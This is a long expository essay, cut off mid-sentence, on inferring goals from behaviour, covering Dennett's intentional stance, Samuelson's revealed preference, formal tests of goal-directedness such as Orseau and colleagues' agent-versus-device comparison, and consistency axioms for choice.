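# The intentional stance: inferring goals from behaviour, and agents whose inner processes conflict

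## What it means to give a system a goal

The intentional stance is a strategy for explaining and predicting what a person, animal or machine does by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the strategy in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later wrote a book about it, *The Intentional Stance* (1987). "Intentional" here refers to the way a belief or desire is about something, and does not mean "deliberate". A wish for rain, for example, is about rain whether or not any falls. Philosophers have used the word in this sense since Franz Brentano.

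Economists developed a similar practice. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, the economist Paul Samuelson argued against explaining purchases by the satisfaction they bring. His work led to the method called revealed preference, which infers what an agent prefers from what it chooses when it could have had something else. Both traditions help an observer who can see only behaviour to infer what goal, if any, it serves.

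### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett's main example is a person playing against a chess computer and trying to guess its next move. Suppose the player has left a knight where the computer could take it, but taking it would open a line of play in which the computer loses a rook. (The position comes from the essay *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), which became the second chapter of the 1987 book.) The player can try to predict the move in three ways.

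From the physical stance, the player predicts the computer's move from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. He traces the electrical energy from the keyboard through every circuit to the output, which on a 1971 machine was type striking paper. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it. The physical stance is useful when something breaks. For example, it is the only one of the three stances that lets a person predict that a flooded computer will make no move.

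The design stance predicts what a system will do from its design, without examining the hardware. A player who has a chess computer's program can follow its instructions until they yield a move, either at a coarse level (a part that generates strategies, a part that tests their consequences) or at a fine one (transistors and switches). At every level, he assumes that each part works as designed. People predict alarm clocks in this way. They expect the bell at the hour shown on the dial, without knowing whether there is a spring or a battery inside. In 1971 Dennett thought that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

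The third way to predict the computer's move is to ask which move would be best for a side that wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board. Taking the knight loses a rook, so we can predict that the computer will leave the knight alone. This approach, the intentional stance, takes one line of reasoning here and no knowledge of electronics or programming. It is also the riskiest of the three. If the program looks too few moves ahead to find the loss of the rook, it will take the knight, and a player who assumed it was good at chess will be wrong. Someone who had read the program would have predicted the move correctly.

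The intentional stance rarely narrows the prediction to a single chess move. Dennett observes that the rules typically allow a great many moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so the stance is useful for ruling out the rest. Similarly, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact orders from what the trader wants and knows, but one may be quite sure that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today.

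Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical matter: the same person may take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. Nor does it matter to the prediction whether the player speaks of the computer's beliefs or of its information store, because the calculation is the same. (Dennett does hold that the patterns which the stance brings out are real, and not only convenient for the observer.)

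### The steps of the strategy

*True Believers* sets out the strategy in steps, and the observer begins by deciding to treat the system as a rational agent. In the 1971 paper, rationality means no more than optimal design for reaching a goal, or a weighted set of goals, within given constraints. The observer first assumes that the agent draws every conclusion relevant to its situation and never contradicts itself, then lowers the estimate of the agent's rationality on finding mistakes.

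Next, Dennett ascribes the beliefs that the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. His working rule is to ascribe every truth that is relevant to the agent's interests and available from its experience so far. This ascribes somewhat too many beliefs to people, since they forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. False beliefs need a separate explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man falsely believes that there is a snake on the bar stool because he believes, truly, that he seems to see one and that he is sitting within a yard of it.

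The third step is to ascribe the desires that the agent ought to have. For people, these begin with survival, the absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and include whatever the person believes to be a good means to them. Bizarre or self-damaging desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. Finally, the observer works out what an agent with these beliefs and desires should do, and predicts that it will do it. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without having read any maze experiments.

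In this recipe, the observer uses the mouse's situation and needs to work out what it ought to believe and want, rather than first discovering its beliefs and desires and then checking whether its movements follow. Dennett grants that these ascriptions depend on one another. He bases them on what the creature needs to survive, the regularities of its behaviour, and a trust that natural selection has designed it well. When a prediction about a person fails, people doubt his rationality only after trying other explanations. They first suppose that he did not hear or does not know English, and they may also suppose that he cares more about some things and less about others than they had assumed.

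The psychologist B. F. Skinner objected that claims about beliefs and desires are too easy to fit to any data. Dennett replies with a testable prediction: if a thousand American mathematicians are asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will answer thirty-five. But he concedes half of Skinner's point, because the prediction assumes that mathematicians are competent and willing to answer, and psychologists still have to explain how anyone becomes competent. So the intentional stance can be a good way to predict what a system will do while explaining very little about how the system works.

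### Choices without inner states

In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands traces the economic theory of the consumer through three stages. Its founders in the 1870s, among them William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras, explained purchases by feelings of pleasure and pain. In the 1930s and 1940s, most economists gave up quantities of pleasure and kept only the buyer's ranking of options as better or worse. Samuelson wanted to go further because he thought the explanation was still circular. His Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), describes economists who said that people act to maximise their satisfaction but, when asked what satisfaction was, could only answer that people would not have acted as they did unless it satisfied them. Without the notion of satisfaction, this argument reduces to the claim that people do what they do.

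Samuelson's remedy in 1938 was to "start anew" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and define preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. A menu is the set of options from which an agent makes one choice, and a ranking orders options from best to worst. A shopper who takes an apple when the menu also includes a pear reveals that she ranks apples above pears. If her ranking is fixed, she should take a pear only when there is no apple. If she takes the pear tomorrow when an apple is also available, no fixed ranking that puts one fruit strictly above the other fits both choices. Samuelson recalled that the idea came to him in an argument with one of his teachers, when he saw that two observations of prices and purchases could be enough to refute the claim that a buyer was maximising anything. Economists have since developed this idea into formal tests of consistency.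 *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands 2014) describes a broad programme that includes several different theories.

The encyclopedia notes that most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call that view behaviourism, which holds that a preference is only a redescription of what someone does. They argue instead that preferences are real states that explain behaviour, as electrons explain what physicists observe. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, use two invented cases to show what an observer of choices alone may miss. In the first, an employer seems to prefer one of two job candidates, but he chose without opening their files because he always takes the one on top of the pile. In the second, a fault in how a man makes decisions leads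 him to always pick whatever will make him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, so an observer can easily infer a ranking from them, but that ranking is the reverse of what he wants.

### What the two traditions share

Dennett and Samuelson disagree about whether to mention the mind, but both explain behaviour by the outcome it tends to bring about. Dennett gives the example of a mouse trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. If the bar is moved an inch further away, everyone expects the mouse to take a fifth step, whereas a mouse that had learned only a sequence of movements would take four and jab its nose into empty air. An observer who knows that the mouse's different movements all lead to pressing the bar can predict movements he has never seen.

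Samuelson makes the same case for economics with an example from optics. A person can memorise the rule that light leaves a mirror at the angle at which it arrived, or can describe light as taking the path of least time. Both descriptions work equally well for mirrors. But when light passes from air into water, where it travels more slowly, the mirror rule does not apply, while the principle of least time still predicts its path. A description of what a process minimises or maximises can therefore be shorter than a list of cases and cover more of them. Dennett goes further and counts economic explanation as a form of intentional explanation, sometimes in disguise. He holds that it succeeds because people are generally fairly good at getting what they want in a market.

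The light in the optical example doesn't want anything. Samuelson himself warned against crediting a falling apple or a planet with freedom of choice merely because its path can be described as the solution to a minimising problem. So a system doesn't have a goal in any interesting sense just because its behaviour can be described as if it served an end.

### Policy, utility function, sub-process

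A policy specifies what a system would do in every situation, whatever produces that behaviour. For example, a commuter walks when it is dry, takes the bus when it rains and calls a taxi when she is late. This is part of her policy, which is the same whether she thinks it over each morning or acts from habit. Rubinstein and Salant use a similar concept, the choice function, which gives the option a person would choose from every menu he might face. An observer sees only part of a policy or choice function. If it has not snowed since the commuter moved to town, nobody there has seen how she travels in snow.

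A utility function u assigns each outcome a number so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. For someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, it could assign the drinks 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would work just as well, because only the order matters in this ordinal use. A system has a single objective when we can interpret its whole policy as an attempt to maximize one fixed utility function.

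A sub-process is a part of a system that pushes behaviour in its own direction. For example, when a man attends a dull evening lecture on a subject that interests him, his drowsiness keeps closing his eyes while his interest keeps jerking him upright. Other authors use the words subagents, selves or modules, which suggest a small agent inside the large one. Dennett warns that a theorist who says one part of the brain sends a message and another part understands it has taken out a "loan of intelligence", and must still show how some mechanism does the work without understanding anything. Drowsiness plainly doesn't need a small agent to produce it, but whether a given sub-process has goals of its own must be settled case by case.

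### The woman and the cake

Imagine a woman who keeps no cake at home. At work she orders lunch a day ahead and doesn't choose cake when it's offered. Yet when someone puts a slice in front of her, she usually eats it.

Samuelson's method has trouble with her choices. On Monday she chooses a Tuesday lunch without cake over one with it, but on Tuesday, if a slice arrives anyway, she usually eats it. No fixed ranking fits both decisions unless something about the two occasions makes them different choices. Her behaviour at the table is also inconsistent, which makes a ranking even harder to fit.

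The intentional strategy does little better. An observer who assumes she wants to stay healthy and believes cake is bad for her will predict the bare cupboard and the empty box, but will be wrong about the slice. He can't explain his mistake by saying she lacked information, because she can see what is on the plate. He can suppose that appetite matters more to her at one o'clock than it did the day before, or he can start to doubt that she is rational. Dennett admits that his strategy gives no clear and stable answer when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves, and he thinks there may then be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have.

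Asking her may not settle it either. She might say she does not really like cake, or that she has no willpower. But Dennett points out that putting a want into words often commits people to something more definite than they wanted before. The forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* goes further and proposes that the beliefs and desires people find in themselves come from parts of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts, or towards the mind as a whole. If so, her account of herself is also an interpretation of her behaviour, though she is better placed than others to observe it.

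She may have one goal that she pursues badly, one goal that she hides, or several goals in conflict. On the first reading, she wants to go without cake, and the slice is a lapse. The empty cupboard supports this reading, since it looks like a precaution taken by someone who knows she slips.

On the second reading, she has not lapsed. Perhaps she wants to eat cake without ever asking for it, so that she can go on thinking of herself as a person who does not eat it. She can still think this after accepting a slice from a colleague, but not after buying a cake or ticking a box. Such a want would be a hidden objective, a single objective that an observer proposes to explain behaviour that looks inconsistent. The agent does not acknowledge this objective and may not know about it.

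On the third reading, her behaviour comes from two conflicting sub-processes. One governs what she arranges in advance and steers her away from cake, while the other responds to the sight and smell of it. The first leads her to keep the cupboard empty so that the second has no cake to respond to.

All three readings fit the part of her policy observed so far, but what a friend should do when he has her to dinner depends on which is right. If the first is right, he should leave the cake in the kitchen. If the second is right, he should put a slice on her plate without asking. If the third is right, he has to decide which of the two processes to side with, and it is not obvious what would entitle him to make that choice.

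## Deciding whether a goal explains more than a mechanism does

All three readings of the woman and the cake ascribe at least one goal to her. But an observer who saw her only at the table wouldn't need one, because the rule "when there is cake on the plate, eat it" predicts what she does with the slice without mentioning beliefs or desires. He has a reason to bring in goals only when he learns facts the rule doesn't cover, such as the empty cupboard and the lunches she orders without cake. So it is worth checking that a goal explains more than such a rule before asking which goal a system has.

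### When the stance works

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance makes its behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable", with no further requirement. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being well explained by an interpretation that ascribes them. Dennett says that an observer can choose whether to take the stance, but that whether it would work is a matter of fact.

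The word "voluminously" matters because a single correct prediction is easy to get. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, a rational lectern would stay put, and it does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the interpretation added no new predictions.

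One objection to this answer is that if the test is what the stance adds to an observer's other ways of predicting, then whether something has beliefs seems to depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without the stance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could do the same with us. They know enough physics to follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead, without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. By this test, we would seem to have no beliefs relative to the Martians.

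Dennett replies that these Martians would not know which changes to a scene would affect what happens next. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see that he or another broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and that the market would have carried on in the same way.

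Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the car's whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. A Martian without the intentional stance couldn't explain how the human made the prediction without those calculations.

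### Patterns and short descriptions

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for whether a pattern like this is real. Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, then added random noise, more to some frames than others.

Sending one of these frames as a list of its 900 dots takes 900 bits. If the frame has little noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it takes fewer bits. For instance, if nine dots break the rule and locating each one takes ten bits, the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule adds little. The list of exceptions grows as noise increases, and in the noisiest of Dennett's frames the rule saves nothing.

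He concludes that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it. He builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can specify it. A person who received a noisy frame as a string of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, would probably see no bars in it, but the shorter description would still exist.

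Dennett gets from dots to behaviour with the Game of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway in which every cell is either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. Anyone patient enough to apply this rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, one can also arrange the cells into a computer programmed to play chess against itself. Such a computer would be enormous. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing one would need about ten trillion cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across.

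An observer who recognises the chess player can ask what White's best move is, instead of working out the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. His prediction is less certain, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. How much error to accept for a shorter description is a practical choice, and two observers can reasonably choose differently. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman differently but mostly predict the same things. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find anything in his errors that would help him improve. Dennett thinks her behaviour then contains two real patterns, and no deeper fact determines which of them gives her real beliefs.

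### Stones, thermostats and look-up tables

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone. Newton's laws give the stone's entire path without reference to a goal. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it travels along a parabola when other paths would also get it there. The stone therefore fails the test for the same reason as the lectern.

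The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally short. Dennett is willing to credit a thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, but he doubts that they are about heat, because the same device would regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to a valve. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without a redesign, until a heated room is the only environment we can think of in which its inner states would make sense. On this account, thermostats differ from people in how rich their connections to the world are.

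A system can also be purely reactive and still be easier to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves from the board position without searching ahead. A description of its mechanism is mostly a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

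If brevity and prediction are all that count, it should not matter how a system produces its behaviour. Lancaster University's course notes *Instrumentalism 2* describe Dennett's illustration. Mary is a person, Ruth is a robot that copies the way Mary works, and Sally is a robot that behaves just like Mary but runs on a completely different program. If the intentional stance works for one of them, it works for all three. Dennett still expects Sally to differ from Mary psychologically, and the difference may show when something breaks, much as a cassette and a compact disc of the same concerto go wrong in different ways.

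In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of a certain length, say an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, because it only looks things up and its programmers did all the thinking when they decided which conversations were sensible.

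An interpretationist can reply that nobody could build the machine. If a speaker has a thousand possible remarks at each of twenty turns, the table needs about 10^60 entries, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Any real system that conversed this well would have to work out its replies in a way that needs less storage. This fits Dennett's claim that his criterion, although it mentions only behaviour, severely limits what a believer can be like inside. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, so the reply is weaker against it. The interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or admit that having beliefs depends on something besides behaviour.

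Block's machine is an easy case if the question is only whether a goal explains more than a mechanism. Its mechanism takes 10^60 lines to write out, while "it is trying to hold a sensible conversation" takes one, so the goal is a much better description, as it is for the Go network. Block's case casts doubt on the further step from "a goal describes this best" to "this has a mind".

Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) contains a thought experiment in which Martians control a human-looking body by radio, through a computer they have programmed with what a person would do in any circumstances. The body behaves just as a person would, so by Dennett's criterion it seems to have beliefs, although it is a puppet.

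The interpretationist can reply that Peacocke has drawn the boundary of the system in the wrong place. The intentional stance works for the body and the computer together, but not for the body alone, which will collapse as soon as the radio fails, whatever it supposedly wants. Similarly, nobody ascribes beliefs to an arm, although it too moves on instructions from elsewhere. I find this reply more convincing than the one to Block, but it has a drawback too.

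As long as the radio works, an observer cannot tell from the body's behaviour where the system ends, so the observer must find out some other way.

### Agents and devices

Dennett leaves it to judgement whether the intentional stance works well enough. Orseau and colleagues replace that judgement with a calculation. They set aside the design stance and compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. The first treats the system as a device, an input-output rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The second treats it as an agent with a utility function, which the observer specifies, and a planner, which is the rule that turns what the agent wants into actions.

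Before seeing anything, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is their probability averaged over all the devices.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which an object can move up, down, left or right. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. It takes a best step towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε. Because ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all its values from 0 to 1. A device's move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead (a wall, empty floor or one of the balloons), which gives 24 possible contexts. For each context, the calculation averages over all the ways of dividing probability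 among the four moves.

Suppose the object moves ten cells to the right across empty floor, already facing right when it starts, so that all ten steps share one context. Suppose also that each step is the only best one for the red balloon and a wrong one for the other three. For an agent that wants the red balloon, averaging over ε gives the ten steps a probability of 1/11. The red balloon is one goal out of four, so G is 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. (The other goals add about one part in twenty thousand to this, which we can ignore.) For devices, the average is

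D = 3! × 10! / 13! = 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286.

The probability of "agent" is therefore (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

The goal explains the steps better because it specifies their direction in advance. Once the observer assumes that the object wants the red balloon, the only unknown is how reliably it takes the best step. Under the device description, all four moves start out equally likely, and "right" becomes the most likely only as the steps accumulate. After one step the two descriptions are still equally probable, provided that the best move is different for each balloon. After twenty steps, the probability of "agent" is about 0.95.

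The result reverses if the balloon is far enough up and to the right that moving up would have been just as good at each of the ten steps. Each rightward step then has a probability of at most one half if the object has the goal of reaching the balloon, and the probability of "agent" drops below 0.01. The object heads for the balloon as efficiently as before, but the rule "keep going right" explains why it never went up, and the goal does not. The same problem arose with the stone's parabola.

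Orseau and colleagues moved the object along several routes and calculated the probabilities of "device" and "agent" for each. The probability of "device" was 1.00, to two decimal places, both when the object ran in circles for 25 steps and when it followed the walls. A rule for turning whenever there is a wall ahead describes the second route more simply than a goal does, though an onlooker might say that the object wanted to avoid the walls. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of "agent" was 1.00, and the moves were roughly 900 times more probable given the goal than given the devices. The object also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. That balloon was so hard to get to that an object reacting only to nearby cells would be very unlikely to reach it, even by a poor route.

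On another route, the object set off towards one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The researchers compared the descriptions by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that each gives to the moves, where lower is better. Describing the object as an agent with one fixed goal gave a loss of 92.1, and describing it as a device gave 64.5, so an observer who allowed only fixed goals would have called it a device. When the researchers allowed the agent to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, its loss fell to 30.3. Under this method, an object that changes goals can still count as an agent if it does so rarely, because each change adds to the loss.

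The last route was random. After 100 steps, "device" had a probability of 0.92, but this does not mean that the method had found a mechanism. Both descriptions did worse than guessing, with losses of 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents, compared with 138.6 for giving each direction a one-in-four chance. "Device" could still get a high probability because the method allows only two possibilities, agent or device.

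So far the lists of goals and devices have been short. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that covers every rule a computer could follow and halves a rule's prior weight for each extra bit in its description. In this version, a goal can have only a limited advantage over the devices. A program that plans for a goal is itself an input-output rule, so anyone can turn an agent into a device by adding the planner's code to the description of the goal. The code adds a fixed number of bits, and the goal's advantage can never exceed that number, however long the behaviour goes on.

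To restore the difference, the researchers suggest penalising computing time as well as length, so that a device incurs a large penalty for planning. But agents incur no penalty for planning, so almost anything may now look like an agent. The researchers propose to compensate by counting the length of a goal twice. These adjustments matter philosophically because whether a goal explains more than a mechanism depends partly on how hard calculation is for the observer. Nozick's Martians could ignore the intentional stance because calculation took them no effort.

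### Comparing a goal with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum-entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese either to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

One way to measure how well a goal explains a mouse's behaviour is to model the mouse as seeking cheese with some rate of success. For each possible rate, the model is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. The measure uses the rate that best predicts the real mouse, which is 80 per cent for a mouse that finds the cheese in 80 per cent of trials. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's moves,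 minus the same figure for a coin toss: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to do so by accident.

A system can score higher for goal-directedness when the goal is hard than when it is easy. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid with a cliff and scored the best policy for each target size. The score fell as the target grew. When many different policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at anything.

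This test differs from the one in *Agents and Devices* because it compares behaviour with chance. A toy that always reaches its charger by following walls could score highly for the goal of reaching the charger, since a random toy would seldom get there. Yet the wall-following rule predicts the toy's route at least as well. To find out whether the goal predicts the route better than the rule does, an observer would still have to compare the two directly.

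The score also depends on what the goal is allowed to be about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the goal may concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how general this problem is. They ask which goals and beliefs an observer who knows a system's whole policy could consistently ascribe to it. Each ascription is an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and in which success may or may not occur at each moment. The ascription fits if no other policy would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in it. The environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents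 what the system supposedly believes.

On this definition, every system has a goal and beliefs that fit it. If we imagine an environment where success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, so the description fits a mouse, a stone and a roulette wheel equally well. The description is trivial because it predicts nothing about any of them.

Some goal-based descriptions of a system single out one policy as the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such a description exactly when it is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing after the same history. For a deterministic system, one can imagine an environment in which the first departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible.

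If a system acts at random, no goal makes its behaviour the only optimal policy. Suppose that tossing a coin to choose between left and right were optimal. Its chance of success would be the average of the chances for left and for right. If one of these were higher, always going that way would beat the coin toss, so they must be equal. Always going left is then also optimal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the formal proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*.

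The argument assumes that the system could have followed any policy, but limits on memory can change the result. For example, a driver might need the second of two identical exits and be unable to remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off with probability one half gets him to the second exit a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do without memory.

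Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 online essay that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The function can be defined over whole histories of the world, giving 1 to every history in which the system behaves that way and 0 to all the others. For example, a machine that only spins its left wheel for ever maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it does so. If any utility function is allowed, saying that a system maximises one therefore rules out no behaviour.

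McGregor and colleagues question whether anyone can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose in *Agents and Devices*. Their theorem shows that any behaviour is optimal for some goal, so the existence of such a goal cannot identify an agent. But Orseau and colleagues use a different test, which compares how simply a goal and a rule each describe the behaviour.

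We can see the difference by counting bits. In the grid world, a deterministic device is a table that gives one of four moves for each of 24 contexts, so it takes 48 bits to write down. Naming one of four balloons as the goal takes two bits, not counting the map and the planner. We could also say that the wall-follower's goal is to do exactly what its table prescribes. This goal fits the behaviour perfectly, but stating it means copying out the table, so it takes the same 48 bits as the device. The goal ascribed to Dennett's lectern was of this kind, chosen to fit behaviour that was already known.

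MacDermott and colleagues accept that any measure of goal-directedness has to exclude these goals somehow. One way is to penalise complicated utility functions. Another, which they use, is to measure goals over variables that leave out the system's own actions. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that explaining a real agent by a belief tailored to fit its behaviour would often be useful. They concede that their framework has no way yet to rank one ascription above another, and they suspect that a ranking should be based on the limits on what real agents can remember and compute.

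### Is there a fact about how goal-directed a system is?

Every remedy for triviality requires choosing which goals to consider and how heavily to penalise them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

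Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that behaviour cannot affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other, so its wandering is optimal. The same is true if the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. These examples count against a definition on which any optimal behaviour is goal-directed. They are less of a problem for maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which is zero when no action changes the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that all behaviours then tie for the highest available score, but a tie at zero seems the right result. Their other objection, that someone has to decide which outcomes count as different, is stronger.

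Their argument from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, the protein in it or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. One policy often fits many goals, and the result of a measure that starts from a list of goals depends on how finely someone has divided them.

They also point out that a second mouse may be competing for the cheese. A mouse that walks away from it may then be bluffing, and an observer cannot tell a bluff from a poor sense of smell without modelling what each mouse expects of the other. These calculations quickly become intractable, which is a serious practical limit, although a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to compute.

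Rajcic and Søgaard also do not think that looking inside the system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems do not encode goals in any one recognisable form, but they acknowledge that the result may be due to the type of program they used. One small experiment cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

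The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard starts from Dennett's remark that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not whether it succeeds. Once two observers agree on a list of goals, a list of mechanisms and a penalty for complexity, they will calculate the same probability from the same behaviour, and neither can change it by preferring another answer. The same is true of any other statistical comparison of models. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this and say that it proves their point, because the observers have to agree before they can calculate anything.

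Two observers who consider different lists of goals come closer to agreement as they see more behaviour, as long as the right goal is on both lists. In the ten-step example, an observer who considers four goals, only one of which fits, assigns a probability of about 0.87 that the object is an agent. A second observer who considers 400 goals, again with only one that fits, assigns about 0.06. If the object carries on in the same way for a hundred steps, the first observer's probability rises above 0.99 and the second's rises to about 0.81.

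More of the same behaviour will not settle how broadly to define the goal. If the grid has only ever held one piece of cheese, "this piece" and "any cheese" predict the same moves, however many trials are run. To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter has to add a second piece. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that goal-directedness scores may be useful in practice, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them and keep to settings where those assumptions are reasonable.

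## Checking whether choices fit a single ranking

Adding a second piece of cheese to the grid gives the mouse a choice. An observer can learn more from several choices than from one, because he can check whether a single ranking accounts for them all, even if he doesn't know what the ranking is based on. The revealed-preference test does this in a few steps.

### Looking for cycles

The observer writes down each menu and what the agent chose from it, then draws an arrow from the chosen option to each option the agent passed over. Next, he looks for a cycle, a path along the arrows that leads back to where it started. If there is no cycle, he can rank the options in agreement with every arrow, so the agent may have been choosing the best available option each time. If there is a cycle, no single ranking fits the choices unless the agent regards some of the options as equally good.

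*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) contains a simple example. A man offered apple pie or brownies chooses the pie. When he hears that there is also crème caramel, he chooses the brownies instead. His two choices imply opposite rankings of pie and brownies.

The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles between two options. As Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) state it in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, an agent who chooses x and rejects y when both are available never chooses y from any menu that contains x. If c(A) is the choice from menu A, and x and y are different options, then

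c(A) = x and y ∈ A imply c(B) ≠ y for every menu B that contains x.

Choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still form a longer cycle. Suppose a woman chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. She never faces the same pair twice, so she satisfies the axiom, but no ranking fits her choices. A trader could in principle charge her for a series of swaps that ends with the fruit she started with. The economist Marcel Richter proposed a stronger condition, the congruence axiom, which also covers chains of choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite his proof that choices satisfy it exactly when some ranking, possibly with ties, accounts for all of them.

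A simpler check is enough for an observer who has seen the agent choose from every possible menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) describe it in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. If the agent chooses an option from a menu, the agent must still choose that option after any of the others are removed. The woman with the fruit will fail this check once she chooses from all three, because she has already rejected each fruit in favour of one of the others. But observers rarely have such complete records, since even ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more.

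### Prices, budgets and Afriat's theorem

In a shop, the menu is every basket of goods the shopper can afford. Prices let us check whether a given basket was on the menu without listing them all. Let pᵢ be the prices on occasion i and xᵢ the basket she buys, so that another basket xⱼ would have cost her pᵢ·xⱼ that day. If pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, she could have afforded xⱼ, so her purchase reveals that xᵢ is at least as good. If pᵢ·xᵢ > pᵢ·xⱼ, it reveals that xᵢ is better, because she could have bought xⱼ and spent the change on more of something she likes.

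The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires these comparisons not to contradict one another. If one purchase or a chain of purchases reveals that xᵢ is at least as good as xⱼ, then

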